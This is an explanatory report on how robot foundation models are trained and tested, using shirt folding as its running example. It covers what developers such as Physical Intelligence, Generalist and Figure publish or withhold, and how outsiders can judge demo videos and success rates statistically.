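# Estimating robotics progress and data advantages when developers stop publishing comparable results

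## How robots are trained and tested

Companies such as Physical Intelligence and Skild build robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. Developers tend to announce a new model with videos, success rates on tasks they chose, and the total amount of training data. Outsiders use these figures to judge how fast robots are improving and which company leads. Interpreting the figures requires some knowledge of how a robot learns a task and how people test its performance. Shirt folding is a convenient example because several groups have published how they taught and scored it.

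### From a recording to a policy

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. For π0, the model that Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, the inputs are two or three camera images, a written command such as "bag the groceries" and the current angles of the robot's joints. The output is a sequence of the next 50 movements, called an action chunk (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). The robot carries out part of the chunk, then the model computes another from new camera images, about every half second on most of the company's robots. To build π0, Physical Intelligence took a model of 3 billion parameters that already related images to text and added a smaller network of 300 million parameters to produce the movements.

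The fullest account of teaching such a model to fold shirts is Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), in which the company published its data, code and failed attempts. The robot has two arms, with one camera between them and one on each wrist. An operator moves a pair of small 3D-printed arms, and the robot's arms copy the motion. While the operator folds a shirt this way, a computer stores the camera images and the positions of 14 joints and two grippers 30 times a second. Operators at eight stations recorded 5,688 demonstrations with more than 25 shirts, or about 131 hours of raw recordings.

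Training on such recordings is called imitation learning, and its usual form is behavioral cloning. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the training program feeds the model one recorded moment, and the model predicts the next movements. The program then compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Hugging Face's first runs made 200,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 256 examples.

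π0 and its successor π0.5 use a method called flow matching to produce movements from random noise, instead of averaging the operators' movements. Averaging would work badly because there are several good ways to grasp a sleeve, and the midpoint between two of them may miss it. During training, the program mixes a recorded chunk A with noise ε in proportion τ, which gives τA + (1 − τ)ε, and the network learns the direction from the noise towards the recorded movement. On the robot, π0 starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the direction the network predicts.

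Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and test them. Hugging Face did so and trained them further on its shirts. Training a general model further on data for one task or one robot is called fine-tuning. Black and colleagues used 5 hours of recordings for their simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. They argue that the two stages complement each other, because the broad data in the first stage includes mistakes and recoveries, while the narrower data in the second shows the task done fluently. A policy trained only on clean demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from errors.

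In Hugging Face's first attempts at fine-tuning, π0 folded 80% of the shirts that started flat and π0.5 folded 40%, and neither folded any that started crumpled. The team suspected that its recordings were at fault because operators had gripped and spread the shirts in different ways. It kept the best demonstrations and added new ones with a uniform technique, for a total of 1,200 demonstrations, or about 30 hours. In some of the new demonstrations, operators took over when a policy failed and showed how to recover. The team also gave more weight in training to moments when the fold was advancing. After more fine-tuning on the smaller set, the best policy folded every flat shirt and 80% of the crumpled ones. Hugging Face mainly credits the better data, but a run that relied on the better data alone reached only 40% overall, so the other changes probably mattered too.

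### Where the recordings come from

Teleoperation data are recordings of a robot while a person steers it. They come from the same body that the policy will control, so nobody has to guess which command goes with which image. The controls are cheap. *GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) describes controls built from parts costing less than $300, and Hugging Face paid about €120 per arm. The main expenses are the robot and the operator's time. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the recordings seems to be useful. The 131 hours at Hugging Face also exclude the time operators spent practicing, repairing robots and agreeing on a technique. The whole project took roughly 1,900 hours of engineering work.

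Recording demonstrations is cheaper without a robot. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, gave people handheld grippers fitted with cameras, which they could use in any room. Other groups had people wear gloves or exoskeletons. If a handheld gripper has the same shape as the robot's, the recordings convert fairly directly to robot movements. Glove recordings are harder to convert because human fingers and robot hands have different proportions. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that such recordings can miss contact forces and the failures that arise from the robot's own geometry and control. The robot arm may also be unable to make a movement that is easy for a person.

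Ordinary video of people is even further from a robot command. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a startup called Shift offered in May 2026 to clean New York apartments for free, and mounted cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps so that it could sell the footage to robotics companies. Video shows hands, objects and the order of steps, but software has to infer the joint commands and forces. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that reconstructs the movement of hand and object in three dimensions, estimates how the two make contact and translates the result into movements for a robotic hand. Such inference can work well on narrow tasks. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reported an average success rate of 92.5% on four tasks from 30 minutes of human demonstrations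 per task, and better results than from the same amount of teleoperation. Video, glove and handheld recordings are together called human-captured data.

Training in simulation doesn't require a robot or an operator for each attempt. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, taught its robot to walk by letting a virtual copy try millions of times and rewarding the attempts that went well. Understanding AI found that practically every humanoid company now does the same. Skills for handling objects transfer less easily from simulation to real robots, because friction and contact are hard to model. Gao and colleagues cite a policy for a cabinet task that succeeded in 100% of attempts in an exact virtual copy of the scene and 25% of attempts on the real cabinet.

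Cloth is particularly hard to simulate. Hugging Face rejected simulation for its shirts, saying it cannot faithfully reproduce how fabric crumples and slides. That claim now looks too strong. *Instant-Fold* (2026) describes a policy that trained in simulation and then folded real garments it had not trained on. On the one fold that earlier simulation-trained systems could also perform, it had a higher success rate than they did across eight garments. Physics still caused some failures. The edges of a stiff garment stuck out instead of draping, and other garments slid on a slippery table. *FoldNet++* (2026) describes training on synthetic T-shirt data first, then fine-tuning on 1,000 teleoperated demonstrations.

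### Running a test

A robot test consists of repeated trials. In each trial, someone sets up the scene, for instance by dropping a crumpled shirt on the table, and starts the policy. The robot works until it finishes or runs out of time. Someone then scores the attempt and resets the scene for the next trial. Hugging Face ran 20 trials for every version of its policy, half with flat shirts and half with crumpled ones, and scored them later from video. It marked each trial as a success or a failure and also gave points for partial progress. With a crumpled shirt, spreading it out earned 50 points of 100 and each later step earned 10.

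Testing a language model is quick by comparison, because it can answer thousands of fixed questions in parallel, often with a program to mark the answers. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that a fixed set of recordings can't be used to test a robot this way, because small errors accumulate. If the robot's hand lands slightly off a shirt's sleeve, the shirt shifts, and the policy then has to handle a situation that may not be in any recording. Gao and colleagues cite a study that checked this on six versions of a robot policy. Error in predicting recorded movements was only weakly related to success on the real robot (an average correlation of 0.31). Success in a simulator that matched the look of the real scene correlated much more strongly with real success (0.92), though this was shown only for the policies and tasks in that study.

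Physical trials take time because the robot has to perform the task and a person has to reset the scene. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 202 minutes for 180 trials on 18 tasks, or about 67 seconds per trial, with a standardized reset procedure. Folding shirts is slower, and Hugging Face's best policy took 96 seconds on average for a crumpled one. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. At 96 seconds each, those trials would take about nine and a half hours per policy, not counting resets. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that researchers typically run only 20 to 30 real trials.

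Much of the labor in testing goes into resetting the scene between trials. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a project that tests policies on many low-cost arms in parallel, where the main manual step is still a person restoring each scene. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that operator time grew roughly in line with the number of tasks and trials. Several groups are trying to make resets work without a person or to avoid them. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) presents a system that plans the reset from whatever state a failed attempt leaves behind. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, an automated station that runs about 850 drawer trials a day and needed three human interventions in 24 hours. A drawer is easy to close again and easy to check, but many household tasks have no such simple reset or test of success. *ScaleEvals* (2026) does away with resets by letting the robot keep playing with objects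 that acrylic barriers hold within its reach.

### What changes a score

"Folds shirts" can describe very different achievements. In both *WARP-RM* (2026) and *ViVa* (2026), the robot takes the garment out of a container, but the tests differ in the time limit and in where the folded shirt must go. Black and colleagues gave their base model one test and their fine-tuned model a much harder one that also included shorts.

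| Test | How the garment starts | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues, base model | Flat on the table | Fold in the sleeves and make one half-fold in about 5 minutes |
| Black and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Crumpled in a bin | Take it out, flatten it, fold it and stack it in about 5 minutes |
| Hugging Face, level 1 | Flat on the table | Make four folds and rotate the shirt |
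| Hugging Face, level 2 | Crumpled | Spread it out, make four folds, rotate it and put it aside |
| *WARP-RM* | Crumpled in a bin | Flatten it, fold in the sleeves, fold it in half twice and move it to a corner in 240 seconds |
| *ViVa* | In a basket | Flatten it, fold it neatly and return it to the basket in 300 seconds |

Black and colleagues report a near-perfect result for shirt folding with their base model, but this was the easiest of these tests. Even when a task is written down, observers can disagree about whether the robot succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall a robot that poured ice into a sink and then tipped the cup over while setting it down. Two of the three authors watching called the trial a failure, and the third called it a success.

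A robot's surroundings can affect its success rate more than its policy does. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, they ran it again from the same starting positions, and it failed all eight times. They did not isolate the cause, but they list sunlight, backgrounds and object placement among the changes that evaluators easily overlook. In a simulated benchmark that Gao and colleagues cite, changes to the camera cut one model's success rate from 95% to 17%. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats camera viewpoint, table height and object position as variables to test, within a limit of 100 real trials.

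A robot's hardware also affects its score. Hugging Face designed grippers with a larger contact surface to hold fabric reliably, and the same policy on a robot with narrower jaws might drop shirts that the original robot held. It Can Think argues that hardware often affects the outcome more than the algorithm does.

Tests also differ in what the policy has already practiced. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides its 50 trouser-folding trials almost evenly among the four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar trousers and familiar or unfamiliar positions. The shirts in the *WARP-RM* test were absent from training. In *FoldNet++*, by contrast, the fine-tuning demonstrations used the test shirts. A success rate from that set-up measures how well a robot handles known shirts, and is little evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar ones.

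Developers often describe a result as zero-shot, meaning that they tested the policy without training data from whatever they count as new, which varies. For UMIACS, the robot and camera configuration were new, but people had demonstrated each task. For *Instant-Fold*, the real world was new, after training in simulation. Black and colleagues use the term for a base model without fine-tuning, although its earlier training had included shirt folding. The term is informative only when the developer states whether the home, object, robot or task was new.

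Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend comparing policies in a single session, alternating between them, with an evaluator who does not know which one is running. Companies that test their own robots in their own buildings seldom offer anything close to this. Two separately published figures are comparable results, good enough to rank the systems behind them, when these conditions match closely:

- The task begins from the same state and ends at the same required state.
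- The robots have similar arms, grippers and cameras, and issue commands at a similar rate.
- The objects are the same or equally difficult, and equally familiar from training.
- Lighting, background, camera position and table height are similar.
- The scoring uses the same rule for success, the same partial credit and the same time limit, and treats retries and human help alike.
- Both figures rest on a similar number of trials, with enough of them to separate the two rates, and on similar starting positions.
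- The policies had similar amounts of fine-tuning for the task, and the same access to data from the test robot, room and objects.

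## What developers publish, what they withhold, and what silence implies

Comparing each company's successive releases gives mixed evidence on whether robotics companies now publish less than they used to. Physical Intelligence, Figure and the startup Generalist used to state how much data they trained their models on, but none gave a total for its newest model. However, Figure now describes its tests in far more detail than it did in 2025, and several other developers still let anyone download their models.

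A performance or data figure can be unavailable to outsiders in four ways, and each supports different conclusions about the model:

- The developer never published the figure.
- The developer published it only for tasks, objects and rooms of its own choosing, so it isn't a comparable result.
- The developer used to publish it and then stopped.
- The developer doesn't let outsiders test the model, so nobody else can measure it.

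### The record by developer

Physical Intelligence was fairly open about its first model. Black and colleagues stated in 2024 that they had trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings. They compared it with two rival models, OpenVLA and Octo, and averaged the scores for the base model over 10 trials per task. The company released π0's weights a few months later.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's size (about 5 billion parameters), its architecture, the time it needs to compute a movement and the scoring rules for each task. It lists the kinds of training data, which include demonstrations on many robots, recordings of earlier models at work, failed attempts and video of people, but doesn't give the total hours. It doesn't mention releasing the weights. It compares the model with the company's earlier models and with human operators, but not with any rival's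 model.

Ai and colleagues also don't report the number of trials behind π0.7's success rates, although they do for the human operators. Ten experienced operators each tried three times to fold a shirt by steering a robot they had never used for that task, for a total of 30 trials. The reported success rates were 80.6% for the operators and 80% for π0.7. But 30 trials can't produce a rate of 80.6%, because 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. The mismatch is small and may have a simple explanation (25 successes in 31 trials would fit). Readers can spot it only because they know the number of operator trials, and they can't check π0.7's 80% in the same way.

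In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a test version of an API, a service that lets customers use its models over the internet without receiving their parameters (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers join a waitlist, upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on computers that the company manages, and then control their robots through its servers. The company says the API gives access to its latest models, whereas for π0 and π0.5 the announcement links to public code.

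Generalist trains its models mainly on data that people capture with devices they wear or hold. It reported a total of about 270,000 hours when it introduced GEN-0 in November 2025, and over half a million hours for GEN-1 in April 2026. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published four months later, contains no total in hours. Generalist disclosed only that the model had been training for more than eight months and that it had searched 1,891,392 scenes for activities resembling one of its test tasks.

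Other details disappeared between the same two announcements. For GEN-1, Generalist compared the model's box-folding speed with π0's on identical boxes. It also reported how many times in a row the robot had succeeded, including 86 times with T-shirts and more than 200 times with boxes. For GEN-1.5, Generalist reported an average success rate across 10 tasks and a standard deviation, but not the number of trials. The only outside model whose scores it cited was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Generalist offered GEN-1 to early partners but announced no outside access to GEN-1.5.

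Figure's reporting of its training data became less complete. *Helix*, from February 2025, says the model trained on about 500 hours of teleoperation data. It also says Figure's robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but gives no success rate. *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, gives a data total only for the part of the system that keeps the robot balanced, which trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion. The evidence of performance was again video, including a four-minute run in which the robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher.

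Figure finally published a trial count in September 2026, for Helix 2.5. The robot attempted chores in 30 homes it had never entered and succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Figure also published its scoring rules, which were fairly strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot got no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the model per task and reset the scene in the same way for every policy it compared. It also posted about four hours of video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

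This is much better evidence than Figure offered for either earlier model, but the test was still private. Figure chose the three tasks, rented the homes and used its own robot. It compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02 and with a version without the broad training on human data, but not with any rival's model.

Figure disclosed less about that human data, which comes from Index, an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. Figure's *Introducing Index* gives many numbers, including 16 million uploaded videos and 30 minutes of new video arriving every second. It also states that every 1,000 hours collected contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments, but it doesn't give the total number of hours. To show that more data helps, Figure trained Helix 2.5 on four amounts of Index data. 爱范儿 reports only that the largest was eight times the smallest.

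Physical Intelligence also prefers ratios. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and other versions with a fifth of the company's data removed. They reported speed relative to an earlier model instead of in tasks per hour. Ratios are enough to support a claim that more data, or more varied data, helps, but a rival can't work out from them how much data it would need to catch up.

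| Release | Total training data | Number of trials | Rival model compared | Weights or outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2024) | About 10,000 hours from robots | 10 per task for the base model | Yes | Weights released |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | Not given | Given for human operators only | No | No weights announced; the company opened an API with a waitlist in October |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 hours, mainly from people | Successes in a row only | Speed at one task | Early partners |
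| GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | Not given | Not given | No | None announced |
| Helix (February 2025) | About 500 hours from robots | Not given | No | None announced |
| Helix 02 (January 2026) | Given for balance only | Not given | No | None announced |
| Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | Relative amounts only | 420 | No | None reported |

Larger companies vary just as much. In March 2025, Google DeepMind described the robot data behind its Gemini Robotics model only as thousands of hours, but it did compare the model with a version of π0 that it had trained itself. Tesla has shown its humanoid robot Optimus mostly in videos and at events rather than in technical reports. Xiaomi, by contrast, released the weights of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in early 2026. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, released the weights of RynnVLA-001 in 2025, though it measured the human data behind the model in video clips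 (12 million) rather than hours.

Researchers also continue to publish exact totals. *EgoScale* (2026) reports in its summary that its model trained on 20,854 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view. Disclosure has therefore declined mainly for data totals at a few companies that sell or plan to sell robots or robot models. These are also the totals that outsiders would most like to know.

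AI developers generally have also become more secretive, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies were most opaque about training data, computing power and what happens once people use the models.

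Part of that fall may come from the index's new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index mostly covers language and image models and doesn't score Figure, Generalist or Physical Intelligence. Still, it suggests that withholding data totals is now common across the industry. If most companies withhold them, one company's silence is weaker evidence that it has something to hide.

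### Why companies withhold figures

The most obvious motive for withholding results is competition. Robot data can't simply be copied from the internet, so each company has to pay for its own. Figure says it first tried to buy data, but that vendors couldn't supply enough with the required variety and quality. It then built a pipeline for its exclusive use, paid contributors $15 million and committed to spending over $1 billion on data and computing in 12 months. A rival that knew both the size of the dataset and the performance it produced could estimate what matching Figure would cost. It might also learn that some approach isn't worth the money.

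A company may also find it hard to state a meaningful total. The data behind π0.7 include skilled demonstrations, clumsy ones, failed attempts by earlier models, video of people and questions about images from the web. Adding up the hours would treat a minute of careful shirt folding as equal to a minute of someone walking through a kitchen. Even with one kind of data, the total depends on the stage at which the company counts. Figure filters its uploads, checks them for fraud, removes near-duplicates and rebalances what remains, so the hours uploaded, accepted and used in training could differ greatly. A company could address this by publishing several totals with definitions, so the difficulty is a weak reason to publish none.

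Privacy also justifies withholding only some information. Index contributors film in their own homes and workplaces, so Figure has good reason not to release the recordings, but publishing the total number of hours would not identify anyone.

Companies also have reasons to avoid comparisons with rivals. A company has to obtain the rival's model, adapt it to its own robot and fine-tune it enough for a fair test, and the rival can still complain that the test was unfair. If the rival's model wins, the company has created bad publicity for itself. Often the comparison is impossible because the rival's model isn't available. Physical Intelligence couldn't report comparisons with Figure's and Generalist's closed models, for example. That doesn't fully explain the lack of rivals in the π0.7 paper, because some competing models were open, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.

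Keeping the weights private also makes commercial sense. A company that has released its best model can't easily charge for access to it. Hosting the model helps the company see where the model fails, and Physical Intelligence says it learns how to improve its models from wider use of them. The weights alone might not reproduce the advertised results anyway. Generalist describes GEN-1 as a system whose performance depends critically on software around the model.

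One argument for openness is what outsiders have done with open models. Hugging Face could run its shirt-folding project because π0 and π0.5 were available, and it published what it learned for anyone to use, including Physical Intelligence. Google DeepMind could use π0 as a baseline for the same reason. A developer whose model becomes the usual baseline gets attention, bug reports and engineers who already know its software. Buyers can also try an open model on their own task before paying for a robot.

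These benefits have to be weighed against the risk of helping competitors, and a company that spent heavily to build a lead in data may reasonably keep its weights private. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold trial counts and scoring rules. Figure published both for Helix 2.5 while keeping the model closed, and it is hard to see how they helped a competitor.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have argued that a company's silence should count heavily against it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers may reveal almost everything they know even when no law requires it.

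Suppose each developer knows the quality of its robot, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every developer were silent, buyers would expect the average, 50, so any developer above 50 would do better by proving its quality. Once they do, buyers know that the silent developers are below 50 and expect only 25 from them. Developers between 25 and 50 then have a reason to prove their quality too, which lowers the expectation for the rest to 12.5, and so on. Economists call this process unraveling. It ends with every developer disclosing except the worst, which has nothing to gain either way.

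Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, added a cost of disclosing, such as the harm from giving useful information to competitors. Let c be that cost, on the same scale as quality, and let t be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Silent developers all have quality below t, so buyers expect t/2 from them. A developer with quality t gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. Setting the two equal gives t = 2c.

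| Cost of disclosing | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 10 | Everyone below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Everyone below 50 | 25 |
| 40 | Everyone below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

At a cost of 10, buyers should lower their estimate of a silent developer's robot from 50 to 10. At a cost of 40, they should lower it only to 40, and the robot's quality could easily be 75. How much buyers should infer from silence therefore depends on a cost that outsiders usually have to guess.

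Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, raised a different objection, that buyers may not know whether the seller has the information. This applies even when disclosure is free. Suppose that one developer in four has never measured its robot's quality. The others will disclose if their quality is above about 33 and otherwise keep quiet. Half of the silent developers are hiding a poor result, and their average quality is about 17. The other half never measured, and their average quality is 50. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they expect about 33 from both, and a developer with a result of 30 is better off saying nothing.

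Real people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player or stayed silent. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more if the guess was high. Showing the number was free and lying was impossible, so the theory predicts that almost everyone with a number above 1 would show it. Instead, players showed high numbers and often hid low ones. Many guessers didn't lower their guesses enough after a silence, so players earned more by hiding low numbers. Behavior came closer to the theory when players got feedback after every round.

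In robotics, the strength of the argument depends on which figure is missing. Trial counts fit the theory best. Any company that reports an average success rate knows how many trials went into it, so Dye's objection doesn't apply. Publishing the count costs almost nothing, so Verrecchia's barely applies. An observer should therefore suspect that an unstated count is small, and it seems sensible to assume no more than the usual 20 to 30 trials per task. The omission could also be habit, since few readers seem to ask for the count.

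Outsiders can infer less from a missing comparison with a rival, because the company may never have run one. Even if it did, the result might depend on how well its engineers had adapted the other model. Outsiders can draw a stronger conclusion when a developer admits that unfavorable results exist. Generalist reported success rates of 99% for GEN-1 on several tasks, and said that some of the other tasks it had attempted did not reach such rates, but it didn't name them or give their scores. Readers can be sure that the average over everything Generalist tried was lower than 99%, but they can't tell by how much.

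That example also shows where the theory fits robotics poorly. In the model, a developer has a single quality and can either prove it or hide it. A real developer can choose among hundreds of tasks and publish a true figure for an easy one, which makes it look open while it withholds results on all the difficult ones. Outsiders also can't check most of the figures that companies publish, including data totals.

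Observers can't be sure whether a large or a small data total is good news. In 2025 Figure presented its 500 hours of data as an achievement because the total was less than 5% of the size of earlier datasets, which suggested an efficient model. By August 2026 Figure was promoting Index as the largest useful robot training dataset in the world. A company has reason to hide a large total if it wants to look efficient, or a small one if it wants to look dominant. Disclosing a total probably also does the company considerable harm, because competitors learn how much data they would have to collect. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a company has either a lot of data or a little.

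When a company stops publishing a total, the omission is slightly more informative than if it had never published one. Generalist had clearly been counting its hours, so it almost certainly had a figure for GEN-1.5. It had also published two earlier totals in support of its central claim that more data makes better robots. A third total far above half a million hours would have supported that claim again, so its absence is a small reason to doubt that the dataset had grown dramatically. But the total may also have become more valuable to competitors as the models improved, or the company may have come to regard hours as a poor measure. An observer who expected the dataset to double between April and August might lower that estimate a little, but has no good reason to conclude that growth had stopped.

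## Judging demonstrations and success rates reported by developers

Robotics companies mostly publish videos and success rates from tests in their own buildings. A video can prove that a robot has done a task at least once. A success rate can also indicate how often the robot succeeds, if the developer ran enough trials and didn't select the best ones. Outsiders can check some of this from the footage and the accompanying text, and they can use a few short formulas to estimate how much chance could have affected the results.

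### Checking a video

Playback speed is the easiest thing to check. Developers often speed up footage because robots running learned policies tend to be slow. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Companies often sped up their videos of bedroom tidying, by up to 10 times. The playback speed varied in a video of Skild's robot putting earphones into their case, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

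If a video has no speed label, a falling object gives a rough measure of its playback speed. A heavy object takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimeters high, so if it lands in 0.1 seconds, the footage is probably running at four times real speed. Generalist labels the speed of its clips, and shows several of GEN-1's long runs at 50 times real speed. At 30 frames a second, such a video shows one frame for every 1.7 seconds of real time, so a quick nudge from a human hand could happen between two frames and not appear.

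Cuts in a video matter because they can join separate attempts. If a chore has five stages and the robot completes each one 70% of the time, it will complete all five in a row on only 17% of attempts. A company that films the stages separately needs, on average, fewer than two takes of each to assemble a flawless video.

Viewers usually can't tell whether a person is steering the robot remotely. Rivière and Denain judged that 1X's humanoid robot Neo did not appear autonomous in its plant-watering video, but they had to rely on appearances. Generalist labels its clips "fully autonomous", but viewers can't confirm this from the footage. People may also steer a robot only some of the time. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots work on campuses and in offices, acknowledges that many unusual situations required teleoperation. An edited video of the same robots could easily leave those moments out.

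Failures that the company never shows are the biggest problem. If a robot succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n takes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good clip in ten takes. Even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance if the company films 50 takes. A viewer who doesn't know the number of takes can conclude from one clip only that success is possible in that setting.

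Demonstration videos usually don't show someone resetting the scene between attempts. If that person always lays a shirt in the same spot, the robot may need little more than one memorized motion to fold it. Rivière and Denain suspect that many demonstrations depend on extensive resetting and a narrow range of objects. Footage of several attempts in a row helps because viewers can compare the starting positions. Footage of a robot handling parcels that keep arriving on a conveyor belt at odd angles is even better.

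It can be hard to tell whether a robot was trained on the objects in a demonstration, but its behavior sometimes provides evidence. When Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door, Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. They inferred that the company had trained it on those particular locks. The company did not show the robot trying a different lock.

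Finally, the amount of data recorded for the task affects what a success means. Google DeepMind recorded 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of shoe lacing, which its robot then completed 70% of the time. For a messier version it recorded 3,000, and the success rate was 40%. Generalist says it used about one hour of robot data for each of GEN-1's results. Both companies trained their robots on the specific task being tested, so neither result shows how the robot would do on a task it had no recordings of. Generalist's smaller amount does suggest that it could add new tasks with less data, if the tasks are about equally hard.

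### The Robot Olympics

A developer can avoid one kind of selection by attempting tasks that someone else chose. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores in five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he designed the tasks to require more than cameras and simple grippers. Within months, Physical Intelligence had taught robots with no force sensors to do many of them, and Holson admitted he had "wildly underestimated" such robots.

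Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports gold-medal performances in three categories, for going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It reports silver in the other two, for turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. The gold task in laundry required reaching inside a shirt sleeve, and the company's grippers were too wide to fit. Its robot could peel an orange only with a tool, and the company didn't count that attempt because using one broke Holson's rules.

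The policies behind the medals succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence counted what it calls initial solutions, so a gold medal shows that a robot can do the chore, but not how reliably. The company also changed the original tasks in small ways. For instance, its robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had imagined a person handing it over.

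For most tasks, Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data. It also fine-tuned a model that understood images and text but had no broad training on robots. That model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so the task recordings alone can't explain the results. The Olympics are good evidence that the company could train a robot to do a chore chosen by an outsider roughly half the time, after recording about a working day of demonstrations. They provide little evidence about chores for which nobody has recorded demonstrations.

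### How much chance affects a success rate

A success rate from a small number of trials can be far from the robot's true rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One that works reasonably well for small tests is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96, its two ends are

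(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Hugging Face's best shirt-folding policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 0.836 and each end lies 0.137 away, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. (A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an upper end of 103%, which is impossible.)

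Suppose a rival then succeeded in 16 of 20 trials under the same conditions. Its interval runs from about 58% to 92%, and most of that range overlaps with the first robot's interval. A direct comparison can sometimes separate two robots whose intervals overlap, but these results don't justify ranking the two. The robots failed six times between them, and if they were equally good, chance would split six failures at least as unevenly as two and four about two-thirds of the time.

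More trials help, but slowly:

| Trials per robot | Interval for a score of 90% | Interval for a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 74% to 85% |

Nvidia calculates that measuring a success rate near 90% to within about two percentage points takes 1,030 trials. It also says that most published benchmarks use too few trials to compare two policies. Nvidia was presenting a simulator, where a thousand trials are practical, but few developers could run that many on real robots for every task.

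The interval also accounts only for chance variation between trials. Discarding a bad session, scoring generously or testing only in good lighting can make the reported rate too high, however many trials the developer runs.

### Runs without a failure

Generalist's GEN-1 handled 86 T-shirts, more than 200 boxes and more than 1,800 blocks in uninterrupted runs. A run without failures limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

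If a robot fails each attempt with probability f, it completes n attempts in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest plausible f is the value that makes this probability 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f when f is small. This formula, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3.5% for T-shirts, 1.5% for boxes and 0.17% for blocks.

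The T-shirt run alone supports a success rate of at least 96.5%, which is impressive but below the 99% that Generalist advertises for GEN-1. A developer would need about 300 successes in a row to support 99% this way, and the block run has well over that many.

| GEN-1 task | Length of run | Limit from the rule of three | Chance of such a run if the robot fails 3% of the time | Chance if it fails 1% of the time |
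|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 7% | 42% |
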